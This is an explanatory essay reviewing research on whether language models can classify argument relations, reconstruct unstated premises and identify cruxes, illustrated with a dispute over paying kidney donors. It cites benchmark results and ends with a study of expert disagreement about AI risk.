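Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, tested whether AI could tell if one argument supported another, attacked it or did neither, which is closer to what an argument map requires. They used 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates. Two of three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled each pair, and the third settled any disagreement. The two initial coders agreed on 76.6 percent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final label on 74 percent, with an F1 of 0.78.

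Those figures don't show that the model is almost as good as the coders, because they measure different things. The 76.6 percent is the agreement between two coders, while the 74 percent is the model's agreement with the final label. If the third coder always sided with one of the first two, the average coder matched the final label about 88 percent of the time (76.6 plus half of the remaining 23.4). That overstates the coders' accuracy, since their own votes helped decide the label. A fairer test would compare the model with one coder at a time.

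Some of the coders' agreement was also due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For example, if two coders would agree on 60 percent of pairs by chance, 76.6 percent agreement gives a kappa of (0.766 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or about 0.42. The actual kappas ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

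The same study suggests the warning about learning datasets also applies to some large language models. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B trained on eight existing sets of labelled relations was right on only 21 percent of the parliamentary pairs. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored about 33 percent.

Attacks are especially hard to classify, partly because they are rare. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 models the correct passages from student essays and asked them to classify 2,407 pairs. Their best method had a macro F1 of 0.585, but an F1 of only 0.43 for attacks. The test contained just 42 attacks, so a few different answers would have changed that score noticeably. Still, a system that misses many attacks can't map arguments reliably enough for the calculations used in formal argumentation theory.

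Models can also report attacks that aren't there. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, by Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), describes a test on ten short debates written for the study. When the researchers simply asked a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, how the arguments were related, about 18 percent of the attacks it reported were cases of speakers attacking their own arguments. In one debate, Arthur opposed a carbon tax because it would raise costs for households and firms. The model treated this as an attack on his earlier point that politicians could not ignore people's economic situation.

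One such mistake can change the result. Suppose a system recorded Ruth's claim that adults may choose for themselves as an attack on her own argument that payment would save lives. In the three-argument map, anyone who accepted either her claim about choice or the charge of exploitation would then have to reject payment. Payment would not be accepted under any labelling, so Ruth would appear to oppose the policy she supports.

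Alfano and colleagues reduced the share of self-attacks to about 7 percent by recording an attack only when the model gave "attack" a higher probability than "support" and "unrelated" combined. A system could also flag every self-attack for a second look, but it shouldn't delete them automatically, because people make concessions. For example, Daniel's remark about the queue supports payment, but the rest of his paragraph attacks it.

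### Where the models go wrong

Pietroń and colleagues reviewed the mistakes three of their best models made on UKP. The most common problem was sentences with "but", "although" or "despite", in which the writer grants one point before making another. One writer declared strong support for the right to bear arms, then said that something must be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The model gave too much weight to the opening and missed the call for regulation. Daniel's paragraph also grants one point before making another.

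The models also missed implied criticism. One person asked why schools should force students to wear uniforms they don't like, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, didn't recognise the question as an argument against uniforms. It also often treated statistics as neutral information, even when the writer was clearly using them to make a case. GPT-5.2 was better at recognising when a statistic supported an argument, but still had trouble with sentences that contained arguments both for and against something.

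Models also matched some arguments to the wrong claim. In about 430 cases, a model reversed the writer's position, often because the sentence began with a word such as "that" or "this" and the model misjudged what the word referred to. UKP consists of separate sentences, so the models did not have the preceding text. A system given Daniel's whole paragraph would be more likely to work out what "that is exploitation" refers to.

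Some errors leaned towards one side, so the models fail the test of even-handedness. On the death penalty, 43 percent of the three models' mistakes were neutral sentences read as opposition. gpt-oss-120b also made more errors on arguments for the death penalty than on arguments against it, although the collection contained more than twice as many arguments against. On marijuana, the most common mistake was to read a neutral sentence as support for legalisation. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate each topic with the position that appeared most often in training.

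The wording of the instructions also affected accuracy. The researchers gave each model four versions of the same request, and the models were generally more accurate when they answered in words rather than single letters. Taking a vote among the four answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on UKP from 78.0 to 80.4 percent, and gpt-oss-120b's from 77.2 to 82.1 percent. In the parliamentary study, adding two worked examples to the prompt barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's score but cut the accuracy of Qwen3 30B, an open model from Alibaba, from 64 to 45 percent.

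Voting doesn't help when every version of the prompt leads to the same mistake. Baba and Chudziak tried having AI agents debate the answer, with another model as judge. Debating every pair corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. Debating only the 14 percent of pairs the first model was least sure about corrected 84 and made 48 wrong. A mediator could use the same measure of doubt to decide which links to check with Ruth and Daniel.

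### Four links in a row

An argument usually has several links. A survey of sellers' incomes might support the claim that most sellers need the money, which supports the charge of exploitation. That charge attacks the claim that adults may choose for themselves, and that claim supports payment. If a system gets each of these four links right with probability 0.74, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the parliamentary pairs, and the errors are independent, it gets all four right about 30 percent of the time (0.74⁴). To get all four right 90 percent of the time, it would need to be right about 97 percent of the time on each link.

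The errors are probably not independent. Some texts are clearer than others, so a system that gets one link in a text right is more likely to get the next one right too. Suppose it gets 95 percent of links right in half of all texts and 53 percent in the other half. Its average is still 74 percent, but it now gets about 45 percent of four-link chains completely right. In the extreme case, where it gets either every link in a chain right or every link wrong, it would get 74 percent of chains completely right.

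One mistake can also lead to another. Pirozelli and colleagues' system begins with the main conclusion and works outwards, so if it picks the wrong conclusion, it asks the wrong question at the next step. The 74 percent score is for pairs that people had already prepared, and a system that also had to find the passages would probably do worse.

A chain can contain an error and still be useful. The system can miss the link between the survey and the sellers' need for money and still find that Ruth and Daniel disagree about consent, but it can't find this if it reverses the link between exploitation and free choice. Two reversed links may cancel out, so that the map puts Daniel on the correct side for reasons he doesn't hold.

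Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5, so the best current systems may score higher. Scores on UKP have risen quickly. A 2024 system that combined GPT-4 with an older type of model scored 68.5 percent, almost ten points below GPT-5.2.

### When trained people disagree

Some of the models' "errors" are disagreements with a doubtful label. Pietroń and colleagues had an annotator recheck 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 and the original labels differed. The annotator judged 205 of them borderline but still counted 355 of the 442 as mistakes by the model. Counting the other 87 as correct would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on that topic from about 78 to 82 percent. The higher figure may be an overestimate, because nobody rechecked the sentences on which the model and the original label agreed, and some of those labels could be wrong too.

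So better labels would account for only part of the gap. They also wouldn't settle how to label a sentence that reasonable people read in different ways. For such a sentence, accuracy measures how often a system matches the majority's reading, which may not be what the speaker meant. When Daniel writes that supporters "may be right" about the queue, one coder could read it as a real concession and another as politeness. A third coder can break the tie but can't confirm which one Daniel meant.

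A tool that works with living people can ask them about doubtful links, so identifying those links is more useful than guessing a benchmark's majority label slightly more often. Conrad and colleagues have published all twelve annotators' labels alongside the majority's, so researchers could test whether a model's uncertainty is higher on passages where the annotators disagreed.

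## Can AI supply the premises people leave unstated?

A system could extract every sentence of Daniel's argument correctly and still miss his crux, because he may never have stated it. Daniel says that the people who sell their kidneys will be those who can't pay their rent. This factual claim implies nothing about what the law should be without a value judgement that he leaves out.

People can have innocent or less innocent reasons for leaving premises unstated. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) explain that speakers skip what they expect their audience to accept, because stating it would only slow the conversation. Speakers also prefer not to state reasons that look weak. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans in which voters mostly let doubtful claims pass when a slogan implied them, but objected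 at once to pilot versions that stated the same claims. Daniel may think it too obvious to mention that the law should protect poor people from exploitation. Or he may leave it out because he suspects Ruth would ask why the law lets poor people take dangerous jobs.

Value judgements may be a minority of the premises people leave unstated. In *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) classified 50 premises that annotators had supplied for arguments about legalising marijuana, and counted 85 percent as factual, 9 percent as values and 6 percent as policies. But some of these arguments had factual conclusions, such as that legalisation causes crime. An argument about what the law should be needs at least one premise about what matters or what ought to happen, and a system may have to pick that premise out from several factual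 ones.

### Two ways to complete one argument

At its shortest, Daniel's argument is that most sellers would be poor, so the law should not allow payment. Here is one way to complete it:

1. Most sellers would be poor.
2. If most sellers would be poor, most would sell only because they had no acceptable alternative.
3. The law should not allow a trade in which most sellers have no acceptable alternative.
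4. Therefore the law should not allow payment.

And here is another:

1. Most sellers would be poor.
2. If most sellers would be poor, the poor would bear most of the physical risk of the trade.
3. The law should not allow a trade in which the poor bear most of the physical risk.
4. Therefore the law should not allow payment.

Both versions keep what Daniel said and reach his conclusion, but they have different cruxes. If he means that sellers would have no acceptable alternative, he and Ruth should discuss whether someone who is short of money can still choose freely. If he means that the poor would bear the risk, he can grant that every seller chooses freely and still object that the arrangement is unfair, so discussing consent would not affect his objection.

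A hypothetical case can separate the worry about choice from the worry about risk. Suppose a public fund paid the urgent debts of everyone who applied to sell a kidney, and only then asked whether they still wanted to sell. Those who went ahead would have had an alternative, which would answer the worry about choice. But if most of them were still poor, the worry about risk would remain.

### Why a valid argument can be a bad reconstruction

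An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Both versions of Daniel's argument are valid, and software can check this automatically. But validity is far too easy a test of whether a system has filled a gap correctly.

Any argument becomes valid if we add the premise that if its stated premises are all true, then its conclusion is true. For example, "My uncle waited four years for a kidney, so the law should not allow payment" becomes valid once we add "if my uncle waited four years for a kidney, then the law should not allow payment". Since this works for every argument, validity can't show that a reconstruction is faithful. Pastor and Oostdijk trace this objection to the philosophers Trudy Govier and David Hitchcock.

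The trick also produces false cruxes. Ruth agrees that most sellers would be poor and still supports payment, so she has to reject the premise "if most sellers would be poor, then the law should not allow payment", which Daniel accepts. A system could correctly report that they disagree about this premise, but Ruth and Daniel would learn nothing about why they differ.

One remedy is to require that the added premise fit an argumentation scheme, a common pattern of everyday reasoning with slots to fill. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued 60 of them. In one of the tweets that Pastor and Oostdijk studied, the writer argues that nobody had proved that Covid vaccines prevent infection, and cites Deborah Birx, a former White House official, as the source. The scheme for relying on an informed source has a slot for why we should trust the source, which here would be filled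 by the premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. A reader can dispute that premise, whereas "if Birx says so, it's true" only repeats the inference. But sometimes more than one premise fits the same scheme. Both versions of Daniel's argument, for example, could count as arguments from negative consequences.

Another remedy is the principle of charity, under which an interpreter prefers the most reasonable argument that fits the speaker's words. Charity rules out attributing to Daniel the premise that poor people cannot make decisions. It doesn't establish whether he is worried about free choice or unfair risk, since reasonable people worry about both. An interpreter who is too charitable may also replace a weak argument that Daniel relies on with a better one he has never considered.

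The rule of parsimony says that a reconstruction should contain no unnecessary premises, which helps avoid attributing a whole theory to someone who made one remark. But used alone, the rule favours a trivial solution, because the shortest way to fill a gap is usually to add the single premise "if these premises, then this conclusion".

### How far people agree on what is missing

Boltužić and Šnajder gave three annotators 500 pairs of claims from online debates about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Each pair contained a sentence from a user's post and a standard claim that earlier annotators had matched to it. The three annotators wrote down whatever premises would lead from the sentence to the claim, without further instructions. On average, their sets of premises shared only 32 percent of their words. One annotator used an average of 3.6 premises per pair and another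 used 2.0.

In one case, a user wrote that a drug would bring a few hours of empathy followed by paranoia and a third world war. To connect this to the standard claim that legalising marijuana causes crime, one annotator used six premises, including "Paranoia causes war" and "Aggression is a crime". Another used a single premise, that marijuana leads to irrational paranoia, which can lead to crime. Someone could easily accept the single premise and reject the chain of six.

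Word overlap underestimates agreement, because two people can express the same premise in different words. "Sellers have no real choice" and "poverty forces people to sell" share hardly any words. But even complete agreement would not have shown that the annotators were right. Boltužić and Šnajder acknowledge that the users who wrote the posts might have chosen different premises, or even a different conclusion.

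People also disagree about whether anything is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three annotators read each of 1,482 tweets about Covid or immigration and decide whether it contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion that took a political stance. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa and equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.516, so the annotators disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance.

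This figure covers only whether there was an unstated premise, and annotators who agreed that there was one could still disagree about what it was. For example, one tweet complained that a recommendation to vaccinate children was based on false data, and also mentioned "SOCIALIST control". Two annotators found an unstated premise, and the third found none. One of the two wrote that using false data is an outrage that calls for action, and the other wrote that manipulating data serves a control agenda.

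Better instructions improved agreement among annotators. In an early trial with three students, alpha rose from 0.018 to 0.454 over three rounds, as Pastor and Oostdijk required the students to write out the argument's structure and defined more precisely which topics counted. Alpha fell to 0.310 in the fourth round, which Pastor and Oostdijk attribute to one annotator's lapses. In the main study, agreement depended heavily on which annotators worked together.

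Pastor and Oostdijk argue that some of this disagreement is worth keeping. They trained two versions of a language model to detect tweets with gaps, one on the majority label and the other on probabilities reflecting how the annotators split. On 149 new tweets, the version trained on probabilities found 71 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent for the other. They caution that the training methods also differed in another way, so the gain may not come entirely from keeping the disagreement. Even the better version was correct about only 54 percent of the gaps it reported.

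### An early success that wasn't

The best-known test of whether machines can supply a missing premise is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which Ivan Habernal and colleagues published in 2018. Each item gives a reason, a claim and two possible connecting premises, and the system has to pick the premise that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that online comment sections have not failed, and the reason is that comments add a lot to an article and the writer looks forward to reading them. The correct premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work, and the wrong one is that they always distract the writer from work.

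A 2018 competition tested whether AI systems could choose which of two premises connected a reason to a claim. The best system was correct about 71 percent of the time. In 2019, the language model BERT reached 77 percent, close to the 80 percent average of people without training in reasoning. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then found that BERT scored as high as 71 percent when given only the two premises, without the reason or the claim. It relied on cues such as the word "not", which appeared more often in correct premises than in wrong ones.

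To remove these cues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the answers swapped. For example, if the claim is that comment sections have failed, the correct premise is now that they always distract the writer. Every word then appeared equally often in correct and wrong premises, and BERT's best score fell to 53 percent, barely better than guessing.

BERT is far weaker than current models, so this result is little evidence of what they can do. But it does show why a high score for choosing premises is not enough, since a system could pick the premise Daniel would pick without working out how it connects his reason to his conclusion.

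### From sentences to formulas

One response is to make the connection explicit and have a program check it. Feng and Hunter (2026) built a four-step pipeline to do this in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*.

1. A language model, DeepSeek V3.2, receives a premise and a claim and writes one to three statements that lead from one to the other.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and another program turns the graph into a logical formula. "A tiger is walking in the cage" becomes two basic statements joined by "and": the tiger walks, and the walking happens in the cage.
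3. Other models compare the basic statements in the premises with those in the claim. The pipeline treats two statements as the same if their meanings are similar enough, and as opposites if they seem to contradict each other.
4. A SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of formulas all true, receives the premises together with the denial of the claim. If it proves that they can't all be true, the premises imply the claim.

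Feng and Hunter tested the pipeline on items from Habernal's task and on short stories with a missing middle. In each case the correct answer was that the claim follows. The table shows how often the pipeline reached that answer:

| Added premises | Habernal's task | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| The dataset's correct premise | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| One generated statement | 48.0% | 62.4% |
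| Two generated statements | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Three generated statements | 56.0% | 71.6% |

The second row shows that the dataset's correct premises hardly helped. On Habernal's items, the pipeline failed to find an implication in about 71 percent of cases that included the correct premise, so such a failure is weak evidence that a premise is wrong. Ordinary sentences lose much of their meaning when translated into formulas, and the generated statements may have done better partly because the model wrote them as short steps towards the claim.

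The pipeline can also find an implication too easily, as it did for more than a quarter of Habernal's items with no added premise. In one of Feng and Hunter's examples, "tiger walk" and "tiger move" are similar enough to count as the same statement. The rule works in both directions, so it correctly implies that a walking tiger is moving but also wrongly implies that a moving tiger is walking. In the kidney dispute, a similar rule might equate "the seller agrees" with "the seller freely consents" and so erase the distinction that Ruth and Daniel disagree about.

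In a second study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), Feng and Hunter also covered attacks. They took 420 pairs of statements from short argumentative texts, divided equally among support, attack and no relation. Without added premises, the pipeline classified 42.6 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 33.3 percent expected from guessing. With up to four generated premises, it classified 55.5 percent correctly.

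But Feng and Hunter told the language model in advance whether each premise should support or contradict the claim, and they generated no premises for unrelated pairs. The test therefore measured whether the pipeline could confirm a relation it had been given. A system that reads Ruth's and Daniel's statements has to find the relations itself, and will probably do worse.

Adding more premises also makes it more likely that some of them are not the speaker's. One pair of statements in the study was that landfills produce a lot of odour and that they are bad for handling our trash. The model first connected the two with a single premise, that odour is a negative environmental impact. When Feng and Hunter asked for six steps, it wrote that odour is a sign of poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health. If the gases were harmless, the longer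 argument would fail, but someone who simply hates the smell would not change their mind.

A yes-or-no check also can't distinguish between two rival premises when both pass or both fail. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) replaces it with a score, where lower is better. The score is the extra conflict created by requiring the claim to be true, as a share of the maximum, minus the share of the claim that the premises already support. For a claim with one part, a premise scores −1 if it supports the claim (0 − 1), 1 if it contradicts the claim (1 − 0), and 0 if it has no connection to the claim.

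The system often can't determine how the statements are connected, so it averages the score over the possible connections, including none. A premise with one possible supporting link scores (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. A premise that also has a possible contradicting link scores (−1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0. Lower scores are better, so the system ranks the first premise above the second.

On five tasks, averaging raised accuracy by 3 to 31 percentage points over a version that used only the most likely links. Most of this gain came from breaking ties. When Feng and Bikakis gave ties half credit, which is what tossing a coin would earn on average, the gain fell to between 0.5 and 6 points. The method also compares just two candidates, so it will choose one even if Daniel would reject both.

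### Checking the meaning as well as the logic

A reconstruction must be valid and match what the speaker meant. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) combines both checks in a system for analysing criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers. A language model reconstructs the criticism and translates it into formulas, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, or if the argument is circular, the model tries again. Otherwise, the model translates the formulas back into English and judges whether they match the original criticism. If they don't, it explains why and starts another round, up to ten.

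Without this feedback, 89.5 percent of the reconstructions were valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness at 2.91 out of 5 on average. With feedback, all were valid, and the average rose to 4.47. Most reconstructions were valid even before the feedback, but many were not faithful, so validity does not guarantee faithfulness.

One of the failures is especially relevant to value disputes. A paper's reviewer had suggested that the researchers could have tried a method that needed fewer resources, and that the results would have been interesting. Without feedback, the model reconstructed this as an argument that they should have tried it, adding the premise that if they could have done something interesting, they should have done it. The argument was valid, but the model had turned a suggestion into an obligation by inventing a value judgement. With feedback, the reconstructed conclusion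 was only that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate.

The score of 4.47 means that the annotators, who were graduate students in AI, found the reconstructions faithful. The reviewers themselves might have disagreed. Moral arguments may also be harder to reconstruct than technical criticisms, for which the system could consult the paper under review.

In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to general debates. They found that the earlier system's single faithfulness check missed many errors, so they replaced it with three checks: accuracy (whether the premises and conclusion match what the writer meant), completeness (whether any necessary premise is missing), and parsimony (whether any premise is unnecessary). The solver also removes premises that no proof of the conclusion uses.

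Their walkthrough uses the argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, which also prevents the development of a potential human being. The system first supplied a general principle that would have treated all practices with this effect alike. The accuracy check rejected it because it would also cover abstinence, which the writer clearly didn't have in mind. The system then supplied the premise that if abortion and contraception are similar in this respect, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. This premise passed all three checks.

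The new premise is more faithful but much closer to the trivial "if these premises, then this conclusion". People can test a general principle against other cases, but it can misrepresent the writer. A narrow premise avoids that risk but explains less about why they disagree.

The system also dropped the writer's remark that the comparison is even closer for the morning-after pill. The first attempt included it, but the solver removed it because the proof didn't use it. Someone who accepts early abortion but not late abortion might think that remark was the most important part of the argument.

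Two of their other examples come from opposite sides of a debate about animal testing. The reconstructed case for testing includes the premise "If animal experimentation saves human lives, then we should not ban all animal testing." The reconstructed case against it includes the premise that if vivisection is morally wrong, economic or medical gains cannot justify it. The crux may be whether saving human lives can justify making animals suffer. The case for testing implies that it can, through the conditional premise, but never states it, so a system comparing the two lists of premises could easily miss it.

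Ryu and colleagues ran their system on 3,175 arguments, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reconstructions had about eight premises each, and GPT-5.2 classified 41 percent of the premises as unstated. In a typical reconstruction, Claude had therefore supplied about three premises that the original text only implied.

All of the system's reconstructions of a set of test arguments were valid, compared with 59 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the checks and 81 percent for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. The difference in faithfulness was smaller. Leaving out ties, an AI judge preferred the unaided Claude's reconstructions to the system's 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2's 49 percent of the time. A human expert agreed with 89 percent of the judge's decisions in a sample of 120. Giving the system Walton's 60 schemes instead of four general types of argument didn't help, as that version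 won 46.5 percent of its comparisons with the simpler one.

The reconstructions were still useful for training. Ryu and colleagues trained small models on them first, then on other reasoning tasks. On Habernal's task, the first step raised accuracy from 86.5 to 90.8 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 91.7 to 92.6 percent for one with 8 billion. The test set has 444 items, the same number as the original, so the word cues that Niven and Kao found may have contributed to these high scores.

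### What a solver can and cannot certify

A solver can prove that one set of formulas implies another. When an argument's premises don't imply its conclusion, the solver can produce a counterexample in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Counterexamples can help a system ask better questions. A counterexample to Daniel's two-line argument is a world where most sellers are poor and the law should allow payment anyway. The system could ask him what would be wrong with that world, and his answer may be the missing premise.

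Solvers can also find contradictions between a proposed premise and someone's other beliefs. Suppose the system attributes to Daniel the premise that the law should not allow a trade in which the poor bear most of the physical risk. If he also thinks the law should allow deep-sea fishing, and that poor people bear most of its physical risk, the solver can prove that these beliefs conflict with the premise. The proof doesn't show whether the system has misread him or he holds inconsistent views.

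A solver also can't verify that a formula means the same as the sentence it came from, or that Daniel believes the sentence. Both versions of his argument would pass every logical check. To choose between them, the system has to ask him. It would learn more from his answer to a case, such as the fund that pays sellers' debts first, than from his agreement with either version.

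## Are the cruxes that AI names the ones that decide people's views?

Calling a premise someone's crux is a prediction that they would change their conclusion if they gave the premise up. Suppose a system reads Daniel's statement and reports that he opposes payment because he thinks desperate people can't freely consent. Daniel, Ruth and a mediator may all find this convincing, but the report is wrong if Daniel would still oppose payment after giving up that premise.

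To test the prediction, a researcher should have the system name the crux, then change or settle that point and check whether the person's conclusion shifts. The system has to name the crux beforehand because it is easy to invent a plausible reason after someone has switched sides. The researcher also needs a comparison, such as changing a premise that the system rated unimportant, since people may waver whatever they hear.

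The kidney survey by Elias and colleagues varied the number of extra transplants and recorded who changed their vote, but no system had predicted who would. The experiments closest to the full test are about forecasts, where later events show who was right.

### When a market supplies the answer

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) used 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. For each question, they gave eight models up to ten news articles and asked for one crux, a yes-or-no question that events would answer within a set 30-day window. A separate model then searched the news to find when the answer arrived. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after.

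They scored the models on value of information, which is how much learning the answer to a crux would reduce uncertainty about the main question. The uncertainty of an event with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit when p is 50 percent and 0 when the outcome is certain. Let q be the probability that the crux gets a "yes", and let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of the main event after a "yes" and after a "no". Then:

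value of information = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

A market shows what happens after only one of the two answers, so nobody can calculate this for a single crux. Dai and colleagues instead measured how far each price moved, using a formula that gives the right value on average, and averaged the results over all of a model's cruxes.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, about equal to a market moving from 50 percent to a little over 57 percent. Picking a random moment in the window would have scored 0.007 bits (a move from 50 to 55 percent). Picking the best moment in hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits (50 to 71 percent), though no model could be expected to foresee every surprise. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Scores correlated strongly with general capability (r = 0.90), so these models' successors would probably do better.

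Small differences in wording had a large effect on the score. One question was whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether they would arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had already adjusted, and moved it by only 0.002 bits. The score therefore depends on timing as well as relevance. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that a price may move because of unrelated news.

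They ran a second check that avoids some of these problems. They told three other models how each crux had turned out and asked them to forecast the main event. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the forecasters' average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176. Cruxes from each of the eight models reduced the error at least slightly.

### Can a model predict where its own reasoning will split?

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked whether a model can name the cruxes of its own forecasts in advance. They define a crux as a sub-question that separate runs of a model answer differently, and whose answer might have changed the forecast.

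They collected about 30 forecasts for each of 15 events on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, such as whether the parent company of Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. They also collected nine forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games. The basketball forecasts all drew on a fixed set of scouting reports, and the model that predicted the cruxes was given every report.

For each event or game, the researchers made two lists. One was a list of predicted cruxes, which a model produced by answering several prompts without seeing any forecasts. For the Metaculus events, the model answered 11 prompts five times each. In one prompt, it had to script a debate between a forecaster who gave the event a high probability and one who gave it a low probability. The two had to get more specific about where they disagreed over three or four exchanges. The model then had to name the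 factual questions that the debate had revealed as the real sources of disagreement. In other prompts, it had to imagine many copies of itself answering, or suppose that the consensus had turned out badly wrong and work out why.

A model made the list of discovered cruxes by reading the finished forecasts in pairs and writing down the factual questions on which they disagreed.

The researchers then drew 25 cruxes from each list and used another model to group those that concerned the same fact. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. To estimate the overlap expected by chance, they kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered". For example, suppose each list has only two cruxes, and the predicted pair forms one group and the discovered pair another. The overlap is zero. But four of the six ways to assign the labels would put one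 of each label in both groups, so the average overlap after shuffling would be two-thirds.

| | Actual overlap | Overlap after shuffling | Cases below their own shuffled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 |
| Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 |

The predicted cruxes matched the discovered ones less often than chance because the two lists tended to cover different topics. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one predicted crux was whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers Iowa State had forced in an earlier game.

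This might only mean that the predicted cruxes were vaguer. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific ones, 97 percent of the new predictions stated a definite value, up from 32 percent. The gap between actual and shuffled overlap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the shuffled overlap fell while the actual overlap stayed at about 17 percent. Three open models from other families also fell short of their shuffled averages. A model was at most slightly better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than those of another model.

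Taking cruxes from one finished forecast worked much better than predicting them in advance. In basketball, these cruxes had an overlap of 18.8 percent, compared with 25.1 percent after shuffling. On Metaculus, they did about as well as chance, as we would expect if they were a random sample of the discovered cruxes.

The study has several limits. Its main results pool all the prompts, so they don't show whether the scripted debate did better than the others. Most of the models were small, and on Metaculus the predicting model lacked the web results that the forecasters had found. The comparison gives every crux equal weight, so the missing cruxes might have been unimportant. The researchers compared every pair of forecasts, including pairs that picked the same winner, so a discovered crux marks a difference between two forecasts but may not have decided either one.

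Even so, a model can list sensible cruxes that have little to do with how the reasoning actually went. A system that knows only that Daniel opposes payment is in the same position as the predicting model. If it has read his full statement, it is closer to having one finished forecast.

### What carries over from forecasts to values

The main advantage that carries over is being able to compare several pieces of real reasoning. A system could ask Daniel to explain his view on different days, or to judge several versions of the tax credit, and look for the premises his answers depend on. It couldn't get the same result by writing Daniel's argument thirty times itself, because the differences between those arguments would come from the model.

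The test excluded value premises. The models were instructed to name objective facts about the world, so "consent under financial pressure is good enough" would not have qualified. A value shared by every run of a model would also never appear as a crux, however decisive it was. If all thirty forecasters of a policy's success assumed that saving lives matters most, comparing them would not reveal that assumption.

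No event will settle whether such consent is good enough either, so a researcher has to change the case instead. Suppose a system predicts that a large group of opponents object to payment because the sellers have no acceptable alternative. The researcher could show a random half of them a version of the tax credit in which a public fund pays applicants' urgent debts first. The other half would see a version with a change that the system predicted would not matter, such as a different agency running the scheme. If the system is right, support should rise more in the first half. This tests a prediction about the group. If a system named a crux for each person, the researcher could run the same experiment and check whether the people it singled out were the ones who changed their views.

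### How much the best human cruxes explain

Low scores for AI mean little unless we know how well people do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting events. The other eleven, mainly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, were concerned about AI.

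Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read each other's arguments, debated online and held video calls. Their task was to find the cruxes that would most change their forecasts of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (defined in the study as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. These cruxes were usually questions that would be resolved by 2030. Participants and researchers together came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes.

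The researchers used value of information to measure how much a crux would change one person's view. They used a second measure, value of discrimination, for how much it would change the gap between two people. Let a₁ and b₁ be the two people's forecasts if the answer to the crux is "yes", and a₀ and b₀ their forecasts if it is "no". If q is the probability of a "yes", one way to write the gap they should expect afterwards is:

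expected gap = q·|a₁ − b₁| + (1 − q)·|a₀ − b₀|

The expected narrowing is the present gap minus this number. For example, suppose a concerned researcher forecasts a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 40 percent chance that evaluators will find dangerous capabilities in an AI system by 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 40 percent if they did and fall to 15 percent if they didn't. A sceptic forecasts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and gives the discovery a 10 percent chance. His forecast of catastrophe would rise to 5.5 percent if evaluators found such capabilities and fall to 0.5 percent if they didn't.

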